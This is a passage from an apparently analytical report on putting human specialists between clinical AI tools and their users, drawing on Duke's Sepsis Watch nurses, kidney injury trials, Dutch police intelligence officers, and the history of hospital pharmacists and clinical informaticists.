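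Escobar and colleagues looked for changes in care that could explain the lower death rate. They found no clinically significant differences in how staff measured vital signs or in the treatments patients received, and they could not rule out a broader change in hospital culture. Among patients who never reached the alert threshold, the death rate hardly changed (relative risk 0.97, confidence interval 0.93 to 1.02). This counts somewhat against the cultural explanation, because a general improvement in care should have helped these patients too, although their risk was low to begin with.

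An earlier randomised trial by Kollef and colleagues, which sent automated alerts to a rapid response team, gives another reason for caution. According to Escobar and colleagues, patients left hospital sooner but were no less likely to die there or need intensive care. The trial was much smaller than Kaiser's study and could have missed a modest effect. The CONCERN trial, in which nobody filtered the scores, did find fewer deaths.

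### Duke's Sepsis Watch nurses

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina turned to specialists after trying a warning system that alerted each patient's nurse directly. Elish (2018), in *The Stakes of Uncertainty*, reports that nurses dismissed 63.4% of its alerts, and a published evaluation found no change in deaths or intensive care admissions. When Duke built Sepsis Watch, a machine learning system for sepsis, its developers suspected that frontline staff with alert fatigue were the wrong people to receive the warnings. They chose the hospital's rapid response nurses instead, according to Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020), in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*.

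Sepsis Watch went live in the emergency department on 5 November 2018. A rapid response nurse elsewhere in the hospital watched the department's patients on a tablet, which flagged anyone who already met the criteria for sepsis or was at high risk. The nurse read each flagged patient's chart and phoned the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible. If the doctor agreed that sepsis was likely, the nurse moved the patient to a treatment list and made sure the department gave the antibiotics and ran the blood tests on time. On an average day, about 14 patients met the criteria and another 7 were at high risk, so the nurse made roughly ten calls in a 12-hour shift, alongside other clinical work.

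The nurses had no authority over treatment, and the doctors they called outranked them. Sandhu and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors in early 2019. One nurse said she didn't argue when a doctor wasn't worried about sepsis, because the doctor knew the patient and she was looking at a screen. So the nurses could choose how and when to deliver a warning, but the doctors decided whether to act on it.

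The specialists put much of their effort into making their calls acceptable to doctors. They grouped patients from the same part of the department into one call and avoided calling just before a shift change. Some opened by asking whether it was a good time, and others mentioned a detail from the chart to show they had read it. In the early weeks, some doctors asked who was calling and worried that a patient they had decided not to treat might later develop sepsis and sue.

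Doctors also wanted to know why the system had flagged a patient, and the nurses couldn't tell them because the software didn't show why. Dina Sarro, who co-led the nurses, says in WIRED's *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* that they gathered more information from the record to prepare for the phone call. Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins, who studied the introduction of Sepsis Watch, call this kind of effort repair work, because new technology disrupts how people normally deal with each other and someone has to fix that before the technology is useful. Data & Society, which published their study in 2020, notes that this work is often hidden and undervalued.

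Doctors told Sandhu and colleagues that a call from a person got their attention at once, while they were more likely to ignore a pop-up alert. But they also complained that every call interrupted them, often with nothing new. One said that whenever he ordered blood cultures, which test for infection, he would get a Sepsis Watch call about an hour later. His order may well have triggered the call. Sendak and colleagues explain that the model's inputs include clinicians' actions, such as measuring lactate or giving antibiotics, because these improve its predictions. Sepsis Watch was therefore probably sometimes alerting doctors to their own suspicions, whereas CONCERN showed them nurses' worries. Duke later stopped requiring a call when the doctor had already ruled out sepsis or started treatment.

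The specialists also introduced delays. Nurses felt uncomfortable judging a high-risk patient on very little information, so they often waited for more results to reach the record before they called. Their caution is understandable, since they couldn't see the patient and expected to be challenged, but waiting used up part of the time gained by an early warning. Sandhu and colleagues recommend that later versions of the programme address these delays through training or workflow changes.

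The nurses' new job also did not give them an accurate understanding of the tool. According to WIRED, one nurse believed that the system searched medical records for keywords, which it did not. A doctor advised colleagues to trust it, saying it was probably smarter than clinicians. Duke changed its training and documentation in response to feedback from the nurses. Specialists who use a tool every day will learn how often it seems right, but they may still badly misunderstand how it works, and can then pass that misunderstanding on to everyone they call.

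There is little evidence on patients. DIHI's *Sepsis Watch™*, a page from the Duke institute that developed the system, reports that compliance with the three-hour bundle doubled during the six-month pilot compared with the average of the previous two years. The bundle is a set of tests and treatments due within three hours, and the reported figure comes from a federal quality measure. By Duke's own count, patients received the three main items on time in 50.9% of emergency sepsis cases in the months before launch. Twice that is more than 100%, so the two measures must cover different patients or count different things.

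Even if the improvement was large, the nurses' handling of AI warnings may not have caused all of it. Before the project, Duke's clinical leaders had found that staff often gave patients some parts of the bundle but missed the later ones. A nurse who phones to ask whether someone has given the antibiotics could fix much of this with a mediocre model or none at all. The formal evaluation can't separate these effects either, because MedPath, a trial registry, lists it as a study with a single group of patients. The interviews are also biased, since 4 of the 15 participants had helped design the programme.

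### Three ways to deliver kidney advice

Acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, often goes unnoticed in hospital, and patients may keep taking drugs that could make it worse. Doctors usually detect it from a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. Researchers in the United States have run randomised trials of several ways to get advice about the condition to the doctors treating these patients.

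*A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) tested alerts sent directly to clinicians. When a clinician went to enter orders for a patient with kidney injury, a pop-up listed any anti-inflammatory painkillers, acid-reducing stomach drugs or drugs from one group of blood pressure medicines that the patient was taking, and offered a link to stop them. A fixed rule about rising creatinine, rather than machine learning, triggered the alert.

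The KAT-AKI trial placed specialists between an alert and the doctors treating the patient. In *Early, Individualized Recommendations for Hospitalized Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, Aklilu, Menez and colleagues (2024) sent the alert to a "kidney action team" of a doctor and a pharmacist. Within an hour, the team wrote recommendations for that patient on tests, fluids, potassium, acid balance and drugs. The researchers randomised the patient only after the team had written its recommendations, which then appeared in the patient's record in half the cases and were hidden from everyone treating the patient in the other half. The hidden half let the researchers measure how much of the advice doctors would have followed without receiving it.

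The ESTOP-AKI trial at the University of Chicago was the only one of the three to use machine learning, and it involved specialists the most. In *Early Nephrology Consultation and Acute Kidney Injury in Hospitalized Patients*, Churpek, Fatima and colleagues (2026) used a risk score to find patients whose creatinine did not yet show kidney injury. Within six hours, a kidney specialist visited the patient, wrote a structured note and spoke to the treating team. In the comparison group, a specialist came only if the treating team asked for one after an injury had appeared.

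| Trial | Delivery | Patients | What doctors did | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues | Pop-up straight to clinicians | 5,060 | Stopped a listed drug for 61.1% of patients, against 55.9% with usual care | Worsening injury, dialysis or death in 23.1%, against 25.3% |
| Aklilu and colleagues | Written advice from a doctor and pharmacist | 4,003 | Carried out 33.8% of recommendations, against 24.3% when the advice was withheld | Worsening injury, dialysis or death in 19.8%, against 18.4% |
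| Churpek and colleagues | Visit from a kidney specialist | 180 | Fully followed 41% of treatment recommendations, against 68% after visits in usual care | Average peak change in creatinine of +0.04 mg/dL, against −0.03 |

None of the differences in main outcomes was statistically significant. The direct pop-up came closest to showing a benefit (relative risk 0.92, confidence interval 0.83 to 1.01). This is no reason to prefer it to specialists, because the trials enrolled different patients and gave different advice, and an earlier trial of purely informational pop-ups, with 6,030 patients, found no benefit, with rates of 21.3% and 20.9% (NHS's *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*). The Chicago trial was so small that it had a good chance of detecting a fall in moderate or severe injury only if the visits prevented about 62% of cases.

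### Was the advice ignored, or was it no use?

Specialist advice can fail because doctors don't follow it or because following it doesn't help. The hospital might save lives by giving specialists more authority if doctors ignored good advice, but if the advice was unhelpful, doctors would only follow unhelpful advice more often.

Within 24 hours, doctors in KAT-AKI carried out a third of the recommendations they received and about a quarter of those they never saw. Delivering the advice therefore raised the share carried out by only 9.5 percentage points. The team made an average of 3.6 recommendations per patient, so this is roughly one additional action for every three patients.

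The intervention changed so little that the trial could have missed a worthwhile effect. Lowering a patient's risk of the main outcome by three percentage points with each additional action would be a substantial gain, since 18.4% of usual-care patients had that outcome. Yet it would have produced a difference of only about one point between the groups. The trial's confidence interval, which runs from 1.1 points better to 3.8 points worse, only just includes that difference. This calculation assumes that the advice worked only through the recommended actions, which may be too simple, but it shows that the trial was a weak test of the advice itself.

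Other results suggest that some of the advice wouldn't have helped even if every doctor had followed it. The pop-up in Wilson and colleagues' trial raised the share of patients who stopped the listed blood pressure drugs from 62% to 71%, with no effect on their outcomes. Experts already disagreed about stopping these drugs, because the drugs may protect the kidneys in one way and strain them in another. Patients on acid-reducing drugs seemed to benefit from the alert, with 27% having the main outcome, against 31% with usual care. But stopping the drug accounted for only about a tenth of that apparent benefit. The rest may be due to chance, or to something else doctors did once they noticed the injury. In China, *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults With Acute Kidney Injury* tested an alert combined with a standard set of treatments. More patients received a diagnosis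 and several interventions, but neither kidney function nor other outcomes appeared to improve.

Prevention may work better, at least for some patients. *A preventive care strategy to reduce moderate or severe acute kidney injury* (Zarbock, Ostermann and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial across several countries that used urine tests to find patients at high risk after major surgery. Preventive care reduced moderate or severe kidney injury in the first 72 hours. Pharmacy Times' *Early Nephrology Consultation Triggered by AI Fails to Prevent Acute Kidney Injury* (2026) reports that 47% of the treated patients in that trial received the full set of measures. In the Chicago trial, doctors fully followed 48% of recommendations across both groups. These percentages don't measure quite the same thing, but they make it unlikely that low compliance alone explains the failures. How much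 the intervention changed usual care may matter more. Zarbock and colleagues note that surgical patients rarely receive this preventive care otherwise. In KAT-AKI, by contrast, doctors were already doing some of what the team recommended.

In the Chicago trial, doctors fully followed 68% of recommendations about drugs, fluids and blood pressure support in the usual-care group, where their own team had asked for the specialist's visit, but only 41% when the risk score had prompted it. The researchers suggest that advice seems less urgent before an injury shows up in blood tests. People who ask for advice may also be more willing to take it. The trial can't separate these explanations, but either could make doctors less likely to follow a specialist who acts on an AI's early warning, because that specialist will usually arrive uninvited and before there is much sign of a problem.

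Both problems seem to have been present. Doctors ignored most of the specialists' advice in KAT-AKI, and at least some standard advice about kidney injury does little good once the injury has begun. The Chicago researchers conclude that prediction tools need to trigger something that reliably changes care, and that their result doesn't show a failure of machine learning. That seems fair, although a trial of 180 patients can't show that the predictions were useful either.

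These trials also tested only part of what a specialist overseer would do. The kidney teams took the alert as a starting point and recommended treatment, but did not look for errors in an AI's output. Their results are evidence about whether specialists can change what frontline doctors do, but not about whether specialists would catch a wrong prediction that a frontline doctor would miss.

### Police officers who replaced the predictions

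The nurses at Duke mostly deferred to the people they advised, but specialists in the Dutch police did not. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) reports a 31-month study of how the police introduced a machine learning system that predicted crime. The police assigned intelligence officers to translate the system's predictions for police managers.

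The officers' role grew in three stages. They began as messengers who passed the predictions on. They then became interpreters who tried to explain what the predictions meant, and finally curators who decided what the managers should see. Neither the officers nor the managers could understand how the system reached its predictions, so the officers could not have translated them faithfully however hard they tried. Eventually they replaced the system's outputs with their own judgement.

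This may have done no harm. Experienced officers could know things about a neighbourhood that the system did not, much as Adam Hart knew about the dialysis catheter. But an overseer should have some reason to think a particular output is wrong. Officers who don't understand any of the outputs can't tell good predictions from bad ones, and will tend to keep those that match what they already believed. An ethnography can't show whether the officers' choices were more accurate than the predictions they replaced.

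A substitution like this also makes system-level oversight harder. Managers may believe they are following the system when they are following an officer, and if crime then falls or rises, they will credit or blame the wrong one. An organisation could guard against this by storing each original output beside the version the specialist passed on, with a reason for any change. Analysts could then check which was right more often.

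The two cases probably differ largely because of what the recipients could check. An emergency doctor at Duke could walk over to the patient and decide that the nurse on the phone was mistaken. The Dutch managers had no comparable way to test a crime forecast, so they depended on the officers' account of it. If this is right, specialists will gain the most influence where users are least able to notice the specialists' mistakes.

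### The missing comparison

None of these studies compared giving users an AI tool's outputs directly with giving them the same outputs through a specialist. Kaiser compared filtered alerts with no alerts. Duke replaced one system with another and changed who received the warnings at the same time. KAT-AKI compared specialist advice with usual care and had no group in which the original alert went straight to the treating doctor.

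Sendak and colleagues considered several ways of randomising Sepsis Watch but decided against them, partly because the few nurses trained to use it might have applied what they learned to comparison patients. Kaiser had neither the technical means nor the approval to randomise individual patients. Escobar and colleagues still list how notifications are handled as a subject for further research. They point out that using off-site nurses is not the only way to avoid alert fatigue, and may not be feasible for hospitals that can't spread the cost over 21 sites.

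Randomising whole wards, as the CONCERN trial did, would avoid some of these problems. Every ward would use the same model, alert threshold and rapid response team, but alerts would go to the patient's nurse on half the wards and to an off-site specialist on the other half. The trial would need about 5,500 flagged patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in 30-day mortality from 18% to 16%, and more to allow for similarities between patients on the same ward. About 1,000 hospital stays a month reached the alert threshold in Kaiser's study, so a health system of that size could probably finish the trial in a year or two.

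The researchers would also have to follow the patients whose alerts the specialist held back, since ward staff would never know about those alerts.

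## How did clinical pharmacists gain a say over doctors' prescriptions?

The nurses who ran Sepsis Watch and the specialists in the kidney trials could advise doctors but not overrule them. Hospital pharmacists have somewhat more power. In most American hospitals, a pharmacist normally has to check a doctor's drug order before the patient gets the drug. Besides supplying drugs, clinical pharmacists advise on and monitor the treatment of individual patients, a role they built up over about sixty years. Their history is only an analogy for AI oversight, since they check the decisions of doctors rather than AI systems, but it shows how specialists gained authority over decisions that a more powerful occupation regarded as its own.

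### From the counter to the ward

For much of the twentieth century, American pharmacists were not supposed to comment on prescriptions. The American Pharmaceutical Association's 1922 code of ethics barred them from discussing a prescription's therapeutic effect with a customer, according to *Towards a Greater Professional Standing* (Urick and Meggs, 2019). In the 1950s, labels commonly left out the drug's name because pharmacists thought printing it would intrude on the relationship between doctor and patient. According to *Empowering Public Health Pharmacy Practice*, a 1951 federal law helped separate the two occupations, leaving prescribing to doctors and dispensing to pharmacists.

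Meanwhile, pharmacists were losing their traditional work of mixing medicines. In the 1920s they mixed ingredients for about 75% of prescriptions. That share fell to 25% by 1950 and 1% by 1970, because manufacturers supplied finished tablets and capsules. Pharmacists had less and less use for their years of scientific training.

Several universities can claim to have started clinical pharmacy. *The Origins of the Clinical Pharmacy Program* (Day, Goyan and colleagues, 1991) is a first-hand account of an early attempt at the University of California, San Francisco. Since 1950 the pharmacy school there had trained students as drug experts who would advise doctors, but few graduates did this work because no hospital had such a job. In 1965, faculty members proposed creating the job by putting small pharmacies on the wards of the university's hospital.

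They had no evidence that this would help patients, and Day and colleagues say people considered the idea because of the school's reputation for research. The acting chancellor, who also chaired the surgery department, approved it and suggested trying it on his own surgical floor. Nurses there were already testing more efficient ways to provide care, and would probably welcome someone who saved them time fetching drugs. The federal government refused to fund the project, and some of the hospital's own pharmacists were among its strongest opponents.

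The service opened in September 1966. Its pharmacists received every drug order on the floor, took over mixing intravenous drugs from nurses, and kept a record of each patient's drugs. They also took a drug history from new patients, an idea that came from a colleague's chance remark.

Two weeks later, a pharmacist noticed that a critically ill woman was receiving two physically incompatible antibiotics in the same infusion. He suggested giving them separately, but the surgical resident, a doctor in training, ignored him. The pharmacist then went to the woman's husband, who was the campus's leading cardiologist, and the order soon changed. Her fever was gone within two days. The case won the service a powerful ally, though one recovery proves little. As in Adam Hart's case, the person who spotted the problem needed a senior doctor to change the treatment.

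Staff soon asked the pharmacists so many questions that in 1968 the school opened a drug information centre for the whole campus. The pharmacists also found that their courses had taught them pharmacology, but not how disease changes the body, how to interpret laboratory tests or how to talk to a sick patient. In 1970 the school approved a new curriculum in which students spent their entire final year on wards and in clinics.

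British hospitals moved pharmacists onto wards at about the same time, because researchers in the 1960s had reported errors in how hospitals gave patients their drugs. The researchers blamed ambiguous prescriptions, nurses' copying of prescriptions and the growing number of drugs. According to Cotter, in *The Clinical Role of the Hospital Pharmacist*, hospitals introduced a drug chart for each patient and sent pharmacists to the wards to manage supplies, and mismatches between the drugs prescribed and the drugs given became less common. Nurses and doctors then began asking the pharmacists for advice. In both countries, pharmacists came to the ward partly to solve a supply problem, which probably threatened doctors less than an offer to check their prescriptions would have.

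The British government commended ward pharmacy in a 1970 report by a working party under Noel Hall. A 1955 official report on hospital pharmacy had achieved little. Anderson (2005), in *Evidence, experts and committees*, uses the contrast to illustrate the growing use of research-based evidence in policy. The health department did not endorse clinical pharmacy as such until 1988, and even then it limited the role to helping doctors who asked.

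### Longer training and borrowed authority

The San Francisco pharmacists held a six-year degree, the Doctor of Pharmacy, when most American schools required five years or less. Making it the national standard took decades. Many pharmacy educators opposed a compulsory doctorate, and in 1985 the association of pharmacy colleges narrowly voted against it. The accrediting body announced in 1989 that it would require the degree anyway, over the objections of the chain drug stores. Urick and Meggs date the end of the transition to 2005.

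Pharmacists can now also complete a hospital residency and earn board certification, which requires further experience and an examination. By 2020 there were 13 board specialties, including critical care, oncology and infectious diseases. In *Establishing a Patient-Pharmacist Relationship*, Karwaki (2021) says that a typical pharmacist has studied drugs for five to seven years before starting work, compared with three semesters for a typical doctor. This difference gives doctors a practical reason to listen to pharmacists, although doctors usually know much more about the patient's illness.

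Even with more training, pharmacists needed legal authority to change a prescription. In the late twentieth century, American states began to permit collaborative practice agreements, in which a doctor authorises a pharmacist to adjust treatment under a written protocol. For example, a doctor might diagnose a blood clot and prescribe warfarin, which prevents clotting but causes bleeding if the dose is too high. The pharmacist would then order blood tests and change the dose within agreed limits. The doctor delegates this authority and can withdraw it.

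States also gave pharmacists some powers directly. By 2003, 34 states let pharmacists give vaccines, often with tight restrictions, and by the end of that decade every state did. Britain has gone further on prescribing, and since 2006 has let pharmacists with additional training prescribe independently within their competence. These pharmacists are no longer just checking someone else's decisions, so hospitals need another person to check their prescriptions.

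### How a pharmacist stops a prescription

A hospital pharmacist usually reviews a new order before the patient receives the first dose, except in an emergency or when a doctor gives the drug in person. The pharmacist checks the order against the patient's age, weight, kidney function, allergies, diagnoses and other drugs. Massachusetts requires a similar check before a pharmacist dispenses any new prescription. The state's highest court explains in *Carmen Correa, administratrix, vs. Andreas P. Schoeck & others* (2018) that the pharmacist must make a reasonable effort to identify wrong doses, allergies and conditions that make the drug unsafe. A pharmacist who finds a danger must take appropriate measures, which may mean consulting the doctor, the patient or both.

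Most disagreements end when the pharmacist phones the doctor, who may correct the order or explain that an odd-looking dose is deliberate. If the doctor insists and the pharmacist still thinks the drug is dangerous, the pharmacist can refuse to release it and take the dispute to a more senior doctor.

A pharmacist doesn't need to outrank a doctor to hold up a prescription, because the drug has to pass through the pharmacy. If the pharmacist remains unconvinced, the drug isn't dispensed until someone settles the disagreement. Sepsis Watch nurses had no such power, so when a nurse failed to convince a doctor, the patient got whatever treatment the doctor preferred.

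The same position limits what pharmacists can do. They can hold back a drug a doctor has ordered, but they can't make the doctor order one that is missing. Holding back a drug can also do harm, for instance by delaying an antibiotic.

Phoning the doctor can also fail to prevent harm. In a Missouri case that Karwaki describes, a doctor prescribed three times the recommended dose of a strong sleeping drug along with another sedative. The worried pharmacist phoned the doctor's office, where somebody said that the prescription was "okay". He dispensed the drugs, and the patient died a few days later. The pharmacist had found the error and could have stopped it, but he accepted reassurance from a person who may not have looked into it.

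### The formulary

Pharmacists also influence which drugs doctors can order. A hospital's formulary is its list of permitted drugs, and a doctor who wants a drug that is not on it normally has to request an exception. A committee of doctors, pharmacists and other staff, usually called the pharmacy and therapeutics committee, controls the list. The committee can admit a drug for general use, restrict it to certain patients or specialists, or remove it.

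The San Francisco pharmacists gained a role in the committee's decisions soon after their drug information centre opened, when they began writing critical evaluations of the drugs being considered. The committee still made the final decision, but its members presumably relied on those evaluations for drugs they didn't know well.

Reviewing an order is case-level oversight, and managing the formulary is system-level oversight. Doctors may accept a formulary restriction more easily than a pharmacist's objection to one order, because the restriction applies to everyone and comes from a committee that includes their colleagues. Pharmacists who do both jobs can tell the committee which drugs repeatedly cause problems on the wards. Hospitals that split the two kinds of oversight between departments would need another way to get that information to the committee.

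### Answering for the drug

American pharmacists need a state licence, which requires a degree and examinations in practice and law, and they could lose it by supplying a drug improperly. Federal law adds a separate duty for opioids and other controlled drugs. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose of issue of prescription* (1971) makes the prescriber responsible for proper prescribing, but adds that "a corresponding responsibility rests with the pharmacist who fills the prescription". A prescription is valid only if a practitioner issues it for a legitimate medical purpose in the usual course of practice. A pharmacist who knowingly fills an invalid prescription faces penalties even if a doctor signed it, as does the person who issued it.

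This duty hasn't reliably stopped bad prescriptions. In 2025, Walgreens settled allegations that it had illegally filled millions of invalid prescriptions for opioids and other controlled drugs (U.S. Department of Justice, *Walgreens Agrees to Pay Up to $350 Million*). In a complaint covering more than ten years, the government alleged that the company had pressured its pharmacists to fill prescriptions quickly (Becker's Hospital Review, *Walgreens to pay $350M to settle prescription fraud allegations*). In October 2026, CVS agreed to settle a similar case (ABC News, *CVS agrees to pay $315 million to settle case over opioid prescriptions*, 2026).

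If the allegation about pressure is true, Walgreens' pharmacists had the knowledge, authority and legal duty to refuse prescriptions, but their employer controlled how much time they had to think. Holding a personal licence may make a pharmacist more willing to refuse, but one who refuses too many prescriptions risks trouble at work and will usually get away with filling a bad one.

Some doctors also objected when pharmacists took the duty seriously. In 2013, after pharmacies had begun asking doctors to justify opioid prescriptions, the American Medical Association declared that inappropriate inquiries of this kind interfered with the practice of medicine. Yet pharmacists could be prosecuted if they failed to ask.

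### When must a pharmacist warn the patient?

Courts have long held pharmacists responsible for supplying the wrong drug or dose. But most American courts still find that pharmacists have no general duty to warn patients about the drugs a doctor has prescribed. These courts rely on the learned intermediary doctrine, under which a drug's manufacturer must warn the doctor, and the doctor must decide what to tell the patient. Judges have worried that a pharmacist who gave warnings would come between doctor and patient, or frighten patients out of taking drugs they need.

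The exceptions mostly involve something that the pharmacist knew about the particular patient or prescription. Karwaki discusses all the cases in the table.

| Case | What happened | Did the court find a duty? |
|---|---|---|
| Eldridge (Illinois, 1985) | A doctor prescribed excessive quantities of drugs | No: intervening would be practising medicine without a licence |
| Hooks SuperX (Indiana, 1994) | A patient addicted to opioids used them about two and a half times as fast as prescribed | Yes: to stop refilling |
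| Horner (Missouri, 1999) | The patient died after the pharmacist accepted an "okay" for a triple dose | Yes: to meet the profession's standard of care |
| Happel (Illinois, 2002) | A pharmacy supplied a drug that was unsafe given the patient's known allergies | Yes: to warn the patient or the doctor |
| Klasch (Nevada, 2011) | A patient with a recorded sulfa allergy died after taking a sulfa drug | Yes: to warn the patient or notify the doctor |
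| Urbaniak (Illinois, 2019) | A patient took a drug for six years that people should rarely take for more than 12 weeks | No: verbal warnings were the doctor's job |
| Long (Washington, 2019) | A patient lost part of her colon after combining an antibiotic with a diarrhoea remedy | No: only the doctor knew her history and the drug's purpose |

The law has not moved steadily in one direction. The Illinois Supreme Court recognised only a "narrow duty to warn" in *Happel v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2002), as reproduced by Go Syfert, and in 2019 a lower court in the same state refused to extend that duty to a patient named Urbaniak. The learned intermediary doctrine left the patient depending on a doctor who did not know about the drug's risk. The New York Appellate Digest reports a 2024 decision that let a malpractice claim proceed on the allegation that a prescribed drug was clearly unsuitable for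 the patient.

In the Massachusetts case, Yarushka Rivera needed an epilepsy drug, but once she turned 19 her insurer would not pay for it without a form from her doctor. The insurer told only the pharmacy. Her family tried repeatedly to collect the drug but could not afford the $399.99 price. The pharmacy's software let staff notify the doctor with a single click, but there was no evidence that anyone did. Rivera died after a seizure in October 2009.

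The court ruled that the pharmacy had a duty to take reasonable steps to notify both Rivera and her doctor each time she tried to collect the drug. The pharmacy did not have to follow up if the doctor didn't reply. One reason the judges gave was that pharmacies already sent such notices routinely, though no law required them to.

A better checking tool can have a similar effect. In 1996 a court held that a Michigan pharmacy might have taken on a duty by advertising a computer system that could detect dangerous drug interactions. The pharmacy had failed to prevent one. Because new knowledge or better tools may expose a specialist to new liability, cautious employers have a reason to define the job narrowly.

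### Did patients benefit?

The best-known evidence comes from a medical intensive care unit at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. *Pharmacist participation on physician rounds and adverse drug events* (1999) describes a study in which a senior pharmacist joined the doctors' morning rounds, stayed for consultation and remained on call for the rest of the day. Leape and colleagues compared the unit with its own earlier record and with a coronary care unit that had no such pharmacist. They randomly selected 50 or 75 patients from each unit and period and searched their records for drug-related harm that better prescribing would have prevented.

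Preventable harm fell 66% in the unit with the pharmacist, from 10.4 to 3.5 events per 1,000 patient-days, while in the comparison unit it went from 10.9 to 12.4. The pharmacist made 366 recommendations about prescriptions over about nine months, roughly nine a week, and doctors accepted 362 of them (99%). Leape told the Harvard Gazette (2000) that pharmacists were "the most underutilized resource at the hospital".

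Only the choice of patients' records was random in this study, although PubMed, a widely used index of medical papers, labels it a randomised trial. The study tested one pharmacist role in one unit, and more than a year passed between the two periods. The comparison unit makes a hospital-wide improvement an unlikely explanation, but doesn't rule out other changes in the intensive care unit.

Later studies found similar effects elsewhere. *Pharmacists on rounding teams reduce preventable adverse drug events* (Kucukarslan, Peters and Mlynarek, 2003) covered general medical wards at a Detroit hospital, where preventable harm fell by 78%, according to Relias Media's *Study confirms importance of hands-on patient care*. *On-ward participation of a hospital pharmacist in a Dutch intensive care unit* (Klopotowska, Kuiper and colleagues, 2010) also reported fewer prescribing errors and less related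 harm, in a country where pharmacists had no well-established role in intensive care.

*A new approach on assessing clinical pharmacists' impact on prescribing errors* helps separate the effect of checking orders from that of joining ward rounds in a surgical intensive care unit. Errors affected about 14% of drugs at the start, 5.1% when a pharmacist reviewed patients' medication, and 3.3% when the pharmacist also joined ward rounds. Most of the improvement came before the pharmacist joined the rounds. Errors were already declining during the review phase, perhaps because doctors were learning from the corrections, so the rounds may have contributed even less than these figures suggest.

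Talking to doctors in person seems to make them more likely to follow advice. *The effectiveness of intravenous (IV) to oral (PO) antibiotic switch (IVOS) interventions* reports that doctors at a Taiwanese hospital accepted 89% of pharmacists' face-to-face recommendations, compared with 65% of earlier written ones. In the KAT-AKI kidney trial, doctors carried out only a third of the written advice.

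Delivery probably explains only part of the gap between that result and the 99% in Boston. A pharmacist on rounds can raise a problem while the doctor is still deciding, and can quietly drop a suggestion the doctor is clearly going to reject. Many corrections to a dose or a drug combination are also hard to dispute, whereas experts disagree about much of the treatment for kidney injury. An AI overseer who must tell a doctor that a risk score is misleading may have a job closer to the kidney team's.

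The evidence on deaths is much weaker. KAT-AKI found no benefit on its main outcome, which included death. A 2023 Cochrane review by Bülow and colleagues pooled randomised trials and concluded that reviewing hospital patients' medication probably reduces readmissions slightly but may have little or no effect on deaths. Many of the medication reviews in those trials were less intensive than having a pharmacist on the ward all morning. Cotter assessed the British studies available in the 1990s and found that most were only descriptive and that many of the evaluations had shortcomings.

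Pharmacists could prevent a lot of harm without a visible change in deaths. The Boston pharmacist's unit had about seven fewer harmful events per 1,000 patient-days. If one in fifty of those events would have been fatal, which is purely a guess, a full 20-bed unit would avoid about one death a year. A study of a few hundred patients could not detect a difference that small, so a hospital that judged its pharmacists only by mortality might wrongly conclude that they achieved nothing.

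### Proof, power or payment?

In San Francisco, the pharmacists started on the ward with no proof of benefit, no new legal powers and no federal grant. The school did not begin a substantial study of their effect on prescribing until 1978, and Day and colleagues say that the lack of data had by then become an obstacle to expansion. Evidence therefore mattered more for spreading the role than for creating it. In Britain, early evidence of medication errors showed that hospitals had a problem but did not show that clinical pharmacists would solve it.

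Payment for clinical work came later still. Hospitals could pay ward pharmacists a salary because they already employed pharmacists to supply drugs. It was harder for community pharmacists, who earned their living from dispensing, to get paid for clinical work. In 1990 the federal government required counselling about prescriptions as part of Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. In 2003 it created a way to pay for reviews of patients' medication under Medicare, the programme for older people. But other professionals could also deliver the reviews, and insurers looked for cheap ways to provide them. Community pharmacists had the training and official recognition but little money to pay for the time, and in 2004 only 5–10% of them said that their pharmacy offered the reviews.

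Doctors gave up the work a few tasks at a time. Britain's Nuffield report of 1986 accepted that pharmacists could help choose a drug, calculate its dose and decide on its formulation, but they would not diagnose, and they would supplement the doctor's work rather than replace it. In 2002 the main American association of internal medicine doctors accepted that pharmacists could join hospital rounds and give vaccines, but opposed letting them start treatment or prescribe independently. Doctors were most willing to give up tasks that pharmacists could do better and that left the doctor in charge of the patient.

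The people who built these programmes wrote much of the programmes' history, and similar projects that failed may have left few records. San Francisco also had unusual advantages, including a sympathetic chief of surgery and a prestigious pharmacy school next door. Many early visitors told the pharmacists that the idea would work only there, or that the pharmacists' jobs would be the first to go if the hospital cut its budget.

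Pharmacists everywhere had an advantage that most new occupations lack, because they already controlled the supply of drugs. They could extend their existing job to include checking prescriptions, without having to persuade hospitals to add a checkpoint. An AI output usually goes straight from the software to the user's screen, so a hospital would have to add a step if it wanted a specialist to be able to block outputs the way a pharmacist can block prescriptions.

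## How did clinical informaticists come to manage hospital software?

Hospitals already employ clinical informaticists, the doctors, nurses and other staff who design and manage electronic records and the automated advice inside them, such as a sepsis score or a reminder to order a blood test. They mostly do system-level oversight, deciding which patients trigger a warning, who sees it and whether it interrupts their work. They seldom judge whether a warning is right for a particular patient.

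### From paper charts to a subspecialty

Some American hospitals wrote their own record systems, but many others moved off paper only after a 2009 federal law offered payments to hospitals and doctors who adopted electronic records and used them in approved ways. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018) note in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* that the payment programme required several kinds of automated advice. Hospitals therefore acquired many alerts that someone had to maintain.

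Many hospitals gave the job to a chief medical information officer, a doctor who oversees the record system. Training was fairly informal at first. According to *The Case for the Anesthesiologist-Informaticist*, one online course set out to teach the basics to 10,000 clinicians by 2010.

The American Board of Medical Specialties, the umbrella body for specialist certification, approved clinical informatics as a subspecialty in 2011. About 400 doctors passed the first examination in October 2013 (HealthExec's *About 400 physicians pass clinical informatics subspecialty board exam*). They already had a state licence, a certificate in another specialty and significant experience with health software. Pharmacists had to win authority from doctors a few tasks at a time, but the leading informaticists were doctors themselves, which probably made it easier for their colleagues to accept them.

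The certified group is still small. ABMS (2025), the same umbrella body, counted 2,972 active certificates in clinical informatics on 30 June 2025, including those of retired doctors. That is about three for every thousand of the 1,025,104 doctors it lists as certified in any field. ANCC, which certifies American nurses, counted 3,536 nurses certified in informatics at the end of 2025. Hospitals can also give this work to people with neither certificate, so the whole workforce is larger.

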